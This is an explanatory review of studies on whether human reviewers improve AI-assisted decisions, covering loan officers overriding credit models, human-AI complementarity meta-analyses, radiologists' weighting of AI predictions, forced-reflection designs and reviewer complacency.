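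Both groups departed from the recommendations to some extent before the slider appeared. Afterwards, the gap between the recommended limit and the actual loan grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders who had the slider than among those who didn't. The lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved some credit from the safest customers to those with lower scores, but they didn't lend more in total.

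Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider. Fewer of their loans went to debt collectors, and their customers' credit scores improved slightly more. But the improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for publicly traded companies or for private companies that used social media.

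Economists have usually expected personal relationships to matter most when the customer is a small private company, because these firms don't publish accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that lenders can now use models to assess many of these firms from other data, which leaves a smaller group for whom a person's knowledge helps. Lenders' recorded comments suggest what this knowledge is like. One lender noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to give it 45 days from the start.

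Where customers had many suppliers to choose from, lenders with the slider did worse than those without it. More of their customers paid late, and these customers' credit scores fell by about 1.2 points relative to those of the other lenders' customers. The lenders may have accepted this to win business. Orders rose by 68 per cent more among lenders with the slider, but that is a surprisingly large increase for companies whose total credit hadn't grown, and the figures rely partly on customers' own projections. They also cover each lender's whole business, so it is unclear whether the extra orders came from the customers who received more generous credit. Still, a model trained only to predict late payment can't take sales into account, and a lender might sensibly override it for that reason.

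The experiment has other limits. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The platform didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer its use from the loans. They also chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, although a separate statistical search for the groups with the largest changes in lending found similar ones. All the lenders could depart from the model to some degree, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with an AI that decides alone.

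### Showing officers the algorithm's reasons

The slider let people add their own knowledge to a decision, but a lender can also give them more information. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu ran a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm. Some evaluators saw limited information about the applicant and others saw a lot. Some in each group also saw the algorithm's rationale, the factors behind its recommendation.

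Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, and how much better depended on what the evaluators saw. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from fairly few corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the override arithmetic predicts.

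Seeing the rationale didn't make evaluators disagree with the AI much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases. The officer who overrides the AI 85 times, 40 times rightly and 45 times wrongly, causes a net loss of five correct decisions. If better information changed the split to 55 and 30, the same number of overrides would produce a net gain of 25.

Evaluators were helped most by what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction, when the factors behind a recommendation don't seem to fit together. For example, a model might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a clean payment record among its main reasons. Evaluators were more likely to override such recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did. General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but didn't improve the results. An officer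 who just has a different view of borrowers will therefore override the AI often without necessarily making better decisions.

Lu said that collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. This result matters for applicants because most of the lending studies can't measure wrongful refusals.

A related experiment, *1+1 > 2?*, was run at a large Asian microloan company. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that people achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to reconsider cases and notice connections the machine had missed, which also narrowed gaps between men and women. An explanation probably helps more when the evaluator has enough information to check it against.

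### Reviewers who raised the price

An officer can also accept a borrower but change the interest rate. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examines human review at LendingClub, a US lending platform, using loan data from 2007 to 2020. LendingClub randomly picked some borrowers for verification, even when they didn't need further checks. The study compares them with borrowers who had identical credit profiles but no human review.

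Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' increases also helped to predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Since a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, the increases themselves might have caused the defaults. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding, which changed interest rates for reasons that had little to do with individual borrowers. They conclude that the reviewers were mainly recognising risk that the algorithm had missed.

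They attribute this to people interpreting the same information differently. That would differ from the other studies, where people seem to help by knowing something extra or noticing a fault in the model's reasoning. But the reviewers were verifying borrowers, which normally involves checking documents, so they may have learned things that weren't in the credit profile.

Some of the increases were probably just caution. A reviewer may fear blame for a default more than for an unnecessarily high rate. In the model that Woo and colleagues use to explain their results, reviewers add a safety margin on top of any real correction. Better prediction of defaults doesn't justify every increase, and borrowers who would have repaid anyway still pay the higher rate. If anything, the Chinese officers erred in the other direction, charging about 3.6 percentage points less than the AI recommended. Human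 review therefore has no general tendency to make lending stricter or more generous, and its effect depends largely on the reviewer's incentives.

### When discretion is worth having

Officers most often helped when they could learn something relevant that the model didn't know. The Chinese officers asked about lawsuits, and the suppliers knew customers that left few traces online. This advantage can shrink as models get more data, as it apparently did for private companies on social media. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort officers' comments into categories, which a lender could add to its credit model. But a person or a machine would still have to conduct the interview and judge whether the borrower's son really means to pay. Officers might also write more favourable comments once they knew that the comments affected the score.

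Officers who know more than the algorithm still need to be selective about when they override it. Wang and colleagues' evaluators did best when a visible inconsistency gave them a reason to intervene, while the Chinese officers changed the terms of loans that the AI was well placed to judge. Incentives can also weaken this restraint, since officers with a target to meet have a reason to reverse refusals, the overrides where accuracy matters most. The company's new evaluation rule reduced favouritism but did not relieve the pressure to approve loans quickly.

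A lender could test whether its own officers help by following the AI's recommendation in a random sample of the cases where the officer and the AI disagree. It would then see what customers borrow and repay on the AI's terms, which Chen and colleagues had to assume. For applicants whom the AI would refuse and the officer would accept, the lender would compare the results of the loans it made with what it earned by lending the money elsewhere. It would lose some good customers during the experiment, including some whose explanations an officer had heard and believed.

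## Do people and AI together outperform either alone in other work?

In experiments on other kinds of work, people usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI 85 per cent, and the doctor with the AI's advice 80 per cent. The advice helps the doctor, but the AI alone would get more diagnoses right. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which here would mean getting more than 85 per cent right.

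If a hospital must keep a doctor in charge, it only needs to know whether AI helps the doctor. If it is free to use either or both and cares only about accuracy, it has no reason to pay for both unless the doctor and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI, which gave 370 comparisons. Some experiments measured accuracy and others quality or error, so the researchers converted every difference to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

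*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison group)/standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. The full calculation also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. However, they did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, working with AI would raise people's accuracy by 6.4 points but leave it 2.3 points below that of the better of the two alone.

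The second comparison is slightly harsh on the human-AI pair, because it picks the better solo performer after the results are in. If the person and the AI are about equally good, luck partly decides which one scores higher, and the pair has to beat that lucky score. An organisation that has to choose between the two beforehand may also choose wrongly.

The average also hides large differences between experiments:

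| Type of experiment | People with AI, against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |

About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a loan. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to establish a gain, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a writer can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

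Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. In a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when to trust themselves. Loan officers at the US car lender, where the software made better loans, were probably in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews.

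### Did generative AI change the result?

There was some reason to expect the loss to disappear. *Confirmation bias (2025)* points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also predated the wide use of generative AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since studied only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, with a difference of −0.35 (95 per cent interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight experiments that had unusual results, the difference was −0.20. The evidence therefore does not establish that the loss has grown, but generative AI has not removed it.

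The newer analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The newer analysis also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the earlier one had found no clear effect. The experiments also differed in other ways, so neither finding shows what caused the improvement.

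Gains over people alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that some small experiments with disappointing results were never published. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably tested weaker models than those of late 2026. A stronger model would do better alone, making it harder for a person and AI together to beat.

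### Radiologists who saw an AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated why adding a person to a good AI so often makes the result worse. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

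Some radiologists judged the same patient with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart so they would not remember their earlier answers. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but they became no more accurate on average and took about 4 per cent longer. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4 per cent.

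Agarwal and colleagues then compared the radiologists' estimates with what someone who combined all the evidence correctly would have concluded. They described each radiologist's estimate with this equation:

log(odds she reports) = *b* × log(evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(her own odds)

The "evidence from the AI" is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds of the condition. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to her own knowledge. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

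Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, considers the history and puts the risk at 20 per cent. The AI puts it at 50 per cent because of the same shadow, which makes the odds nine times those for a typical patient. If the radiologist treats this as fresh evidence, the equation raises her estimate to 34 per cent. But she had already taken the shadow into account, so if the AI had nothing else to go on, she should have stayed at 20 per cent.

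Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of the benefit. Counting the same evidence twice can leave the radiologist worse off than if she had never seen the prediction. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's evidence its full weight but still counted the shadow twice, she would report 73 per cent.

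The AI came from a 2019 academic project, and a newer one would probably make better predictions. Better predictions alone would not help radiologists judge how much of the AI's information they already had. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless training can correct both errors.

### When the person and the AI know the same things

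Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out how much damage this double counting does. In their model, someone has to estimate a number, such as an applicant's future income. The quality of each source of information is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so more precise information has smaller errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

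person alone = 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone = 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI = 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last formula applies to a person who treats the AI's information as entirely new. If all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.5 alone. Together they do better only if they share less than three-quarters of the AI's information:

| Share of the AI's information that the person already has | Average squared error together |
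|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 |

The AI's quality also matters. If the overlap is 67 per cent and the other precisions stay at 1, the person and the AI together outperform either alone only when the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10. A weaker AI adds too little to make up for the double counting, and a stronger one does better alone. With an overlap of 30 per cent, even a weak AI helps, and the person remains useful until the AI's precision reaches about 2.2.

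A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than either would alone. So in this model, a very good AI outperforms the pair only because the person misuses it. Amin and colleagues leave out the radiologists' other error, which is giving the AI too little weight. That error would reduce the damage from double counting.

Rereading bank statements that the software has already processed could therefore do harm, because a loan officer who agrees with the software may become more confident without good reason.

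### Why a group can do better than a reviewer

A study that pooled answers from several doctors and AI models had far more favourable results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models made from over 2,100 written case descriptions. They simulated groups by combining these diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 per cent of the individual doctors, but mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models. Adding a single AI model to a group of doctors improved its diagnoses, as did adding a doctor to a group of AI models.

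The mixed groups did well because doctors and AI models made different mistakes, and doctors often knew the diagnosis when the AI models failed. Suppose two doctors and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

That is almost 90 per cent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

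One person reviewing an AI's output has no other doctor to outvote her, and she has to decide by herself how much weight the AI's answer deserves. She may also see that answer before she has settled on her own, so her errors can come to resemble the AI's. The radiology experiment shows how much this can matter. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's predictions, and the combination did better than the AI alone. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it rated the patient with the condition as more likely to have it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the AI. When the radiologists did the combining themselves, there was no average gain.

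Pooling also has limits. Members of the diagnostic groups never met a patient or talked to each other, and a hospital that wanted several doctors' opinions on every case would have to pay and wait for them. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions (2026)* adds that with more than two participants, the result depends on who acts first and how their answers are combined.

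Pooling also gains little when everyone makes the same mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate exactly how similar the errors can be before pooling stops helping. Their general point is sensible, but their formulas are unreliable. One implies that two people who guess at random on yes-or-no questions would together be right 75 per cent of the time. In a worked example for another, they report a limit of 0.8 on the correlation between errors, but the formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can be higher than 1.

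### Counting corrections in both directions

There is a simpler condition that an organisation can check with its own records. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Suppose that the doctor never departs from an answer on which she and the AI agree. Overriding the AI here means keeping her own answer when the two disagree. As with the loan officers, she and the AI together beat the AI alone if her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones. They also beat the doctor alone if:

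wrong answers she changes when the AI is right > right answers she changes when the AI is wrong

Complementarity requires both. Doctors occasionally reject an answer that they and the AI agree on, presumably after a second look. In the exact conditions for both comparisons, it is a gain when a doctor corrects a shared mistake and a loss when she rejects a shared right answer.

Two of the studies show how this works:

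| | Knee scans | Videos of the bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor keeps a right answer, AI wrong | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor keeps a wrong answer, AI right | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor changes a wrong answer, AI right | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor changes a right answer, AI wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Accuracy of doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
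| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |

With the knee scans, the AI helped the doctors slightly. But when they disagreed with it and kept their own answers, they were wrong more often than right, so the AI alone would have done better than the two together. With the bowel videos, both conditions were easily met. The AI was less accurate than the doctors but still raised their accuracy by about three percentage points.

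Only three of the seven studies found complementarity. The doctors were initially more accurate than the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four, which fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. The problem seems different in their knee-scan data, where doctors kept their own answer in 87 per cent of disagreements. They seem to have ignored a more accurate AI, much as the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

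The two conditions follow from counting right and wrong answers, so they hold for any work in which the correct answer eventually becomes known. An organisation can use them to check whether it has achieved complementarity, but not to work out how to achieve it. To use them, a lender would have to record each loan officer's opinion before the officer saw the model's recommendation, and it still wouldn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

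### What a banker adds for the customer

Customers may be more willing to follow an AI's advice when a person is involved, even if the person doesn't make the advice more accurate. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this in 2021 with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. An AI predicted which loans would default, and 27 bankers gave advice on some of the loans before and after seeing its risk assessments. The bankers' final recommendations sometimes differed from the AI's and were on average 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

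The researchers then gave 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans and randomly assigned the advice they received. Some customers received the AI's advice, and others received the advice that bankers had produced with the AI. The researchers told only some of this second group that an AI had been involved. For four loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. Customers followed that advice in 79.2 per cent of decisions when they knew it came from a banker working with AI, compared with 68.3 per cent when it came from the AI alone.

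Customers who believed a banker had worked without AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so they don't seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate. The effect was stronger for riskier loans, and a further online experiment suggested that customers felt more emotional trust when a person was involved.

Yang and colleagues found that customers earned more as a result. That depended on the advice, which was right for seven of the ten loans, whether it came from the AI or the bankers. If it had been wrong for seven, the banker's involvement would have led customers to lose more money. A bank that adds a person to reassure its customers therefore needs some other way to make sure the advice is reliable.

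## Does slower deliberation make a reviewer's decision better?

More time improves a decision only if the reviewer uses it well. The loan officer who phoned the applicant about her lawsuit learned that the roof had leaked and that the two sides had settled. The officer could also have noticed that the court record gave a different date of birth, or written down her own view of the file before opening the software's recommendation. But she would have learned nothing new from rereading bank statements that the software had already processed. A tired or hurried officer may keep a file open longer without thinking harder about it, and one who trusts the software may see no reason to check the file.

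Extra time also makes other applicants wait longer. If a lone officer receives 1.6 applications an hour, lengthening her average review from 30 minutes to 33 raises the average turnaround time from 2.5 hours to about 4.6. A lender should therefore want evidence that the extra three minutes improve her decisions.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar obstacles, known as cognitive forcing functions, stop people from accepting bad advice from an AI. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

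Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. Another group had no AI.

| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Advice behind an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, yet they made no detectable difference overall. The averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from about 72 to 67 per cent:

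advice shown immediately = 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 72 = 56

advice behind an obstacle = 0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 67 = 57

People who stop to question advice also question good advice. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same two changes would have lowered overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Overrides become riskier as a lender's model improves for the same reason.

The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that giving an answer first worked better than waiting. Participants found the obstacles more complex to use. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a lender that asks its officers which screen they prefer may choose the wrong one.

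Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy it more. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Those who enjoy effortful thinking more also liked the obstacles less. The researchers worry that forced reflection mainly helps those who already do well, but the evidence for a widening gap is fairly weak, because the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, at choosing the ingredient alone.

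### Giving more time to doubtful cases

A lender that can't give every file more time could move time from easy files to hard ones. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The researchers reversed the AI's prediction in eight of the 36 cases, choosing ones where participants should have known better. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had.

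The second experiment had 479 participants, who saw three useful facts that the AI lacked. Some had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was below 75 per cent and 10 seconds otherwise. Others had the same average time, divided equally or at random.

| | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds for every case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
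| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and people knew whether it was unsure | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the doubtful cases brought no overall gain. Telling people that the AI was unsure helped somewhat, at least when the AI was also wrong. But people who never saw its prediction did far better in those cases with the same 25 seconds, so the extra time did not fully offset the harm of seeing a wrong prediction.

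The extra time may also have led people to underestimate the AI, as Rastogi and colleagues suggest. When the AI was confident, people who had long pauses only for its weakest cases agreed with it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the groups with equal or random time. An officer who receives a file for careful review should therefore know why she has received it.

### Who should judge first?

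A reviewer could judge the case before she sees the AI's prediction, to limit the harm a wrong one does. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

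The eight radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 per cent of those where they and the AI disagreed. When the AI reported a finding, they reported it too in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent among the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start. For findings on which experts usually agree, the radiologists who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent compared with 62) but less often when it was right (94 per cent compared with 96).

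Overall accuracy was 90 per cent for radiologists who judged first and 91 per cent for those who saw the AI's answers immediately. Accuracy is a poor measure of skill here, because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present and someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93 per cent. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on an X-ray, so judging first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in time or accuracy.

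The order mattered least for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined these carefully whatever the AI reported. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start seemed to treat disagreement as a warning. When they reported a finding that the AI had not, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent among those who had judged first.

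A trial with a language model, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), had a somewhat different result. It gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the others. They also finished slightly sooner, in 631 seconds per case compared with 688, though that difference could be chance too.

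The doctors who answered first were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. Their total score was 75 per cent before they consulted the AI. Afterwards, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI compared its opinion with theirs and commented on the disagreements, which probably gave them more to act on than the yes-or-no answer and confidence figure the radiologists saw. However, the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

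Having the person answer first also creates a new problem with language models, because the person's answer can influence the model's. The doctors pasted their own answers into the conversation along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns the same problem. If an officer types her opinion into a chat window, the AI may repeat it as if it were a second opinion. To prevent this, the lender can have the software store its recommendation before she writes anything.

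### Do reviewers make less effort when the AI is better?

A reviewer who expects the AI to be right has less reason to check it. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this with a simple model. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, checking a candidate costs her *C*, and checking always reveals the right answer. If *p* is the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, she checks only when:

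*C* < *p* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.1, she checks candidates whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 and follows the AI for the rest. A more precise AI gives more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so she checks fewer candidates. The AI will be wrong about some of the candidates she no longer checks, so the final decisions can get worse as the AI becomes more precise.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, only on mathematical ability, which a test had already measured. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

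Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about 30 seconds on an application, compared with roughly 19 seconds for those with the 85 per cent AI and 20 for those with none. They followed its advice about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the better AI. Recruiters with the better AI therefore put in less effort than those with the 75 per cent AI, at least as measured in time, although the number of sections they opened did not differ significantly.

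The effect on their decisions is much less certain. Recruiters with the worse AI were right about 75.4 per cent of the time and those with the better AI about 74.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim that the better AI led to worse judgements is based on a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were, and even there the evidence is borderline. Both groups did worse than the better AI would have done alone, at 85 per cent. Here, an organisation would have done better to use the stronger AI without reviewers than to follow the paper's advice and consider giving them a weaker one.

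The recruiters' extra 11 seconds also did little to improve their accuracy. In the model, a reviewer who makes the effort always learns the truth, but these recruiters could not interview anyone and saw only part of each candidate's qualifications. A loan officer who can phone the applicant may learn more from her effort.

Too much trust can do far more damage when an AI that has been reliable starts to make mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The supposed AI was right for the first ten, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when it was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Even the experts often followed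 a suggestion that they would probably have rejected on their own.

### Do these effects persist with language models?

Reviewers still tend to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors also judged whether the sources that the model cited supported its answer. When at least one did, doctors who had first been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when no source did. But doctors resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it had a supporting source, compared with 92 per cent when it had none. Checking a source is a form of deliberation, and here it often seems to have given doctors a reason to accept a mistake. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random,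 so the wrong answers with supporting sources may also have been more plausible.

Review can work better when an expert can see the errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses, such as a feature that was absent from the heart scan. The doctors usually caught them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. A loan officer could similarly catch a payslip fabricated by a model by opening the file, but she would have nothing to check a slightly wrong probability of default against.

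Better answers may still take longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. Forced reflection is still a common recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists extra clicks and disclaimers among the remedies, while *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can reduce performance. The trials with language models show that people still accept bad advice, but not that a compulsory pause would make final decisions more accurate. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, whose mistakes are probably rarer and harder to spot.

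### Admissions officers and the luck of the score

Experts with plenty of other information don't necessarily follow a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two boosted-tree models, one on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. The models predicted past admissions about equally well. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73 per cent of them. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw.

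If officers had simply followed the score, an applicant's chances would have depended on the arbitrary choice of which score officers saw. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores.

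The experiment rules out an effect much larger than 1 percentage point. The university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so a lucky score could still have raised someone's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether officers mostly ignored the scores or used them sensibly without reacting to small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Officers also read essays and reference letters, and the models had no access to the letters.

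The result is encouraging for anyone worried that reviewers merely repeat software's output. But it doesn't show that careful reading led to better admissions decisions, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit and no comparison group of officers who read faster.

### What a hearing is worth

Deliberation can matter for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose a lender found that phoning applicants never changed its default rate. The woman with the leaking roof could still complain that the lender had refused her because of a lawsuit without asking what happened. She may want someone to listen to her, explain the decision and answer for it if it is wrong, three of the roles Crootof and colleagues list.

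These roles require more than a person's presence. If the officer has to refuse everyone with a red light, a sympathetic phone call isn't a real hearing, because nothing the applicant says can change the result. Lee and colleagues cite Ben Green's research on how institutions have repeatedly used human oversight to justify systems whose underlying problems remained. They also note that their result doesn't answer the objection that people have little opportunity to contest such predictions.

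Delay harms applicants whether or not the eventual decision is right, but a lender can offer a real hearing without making everyone wait for it. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software would approve 800 of them, and arranging a call takes three days. If the lender calls everyone before deciding, applicants wait a total of 3,000 days. If it decides immediately and offers a call to the 200 it refused, they wait at most 600 days in total, and the other 800 can pay for their car repairs that afternoon.

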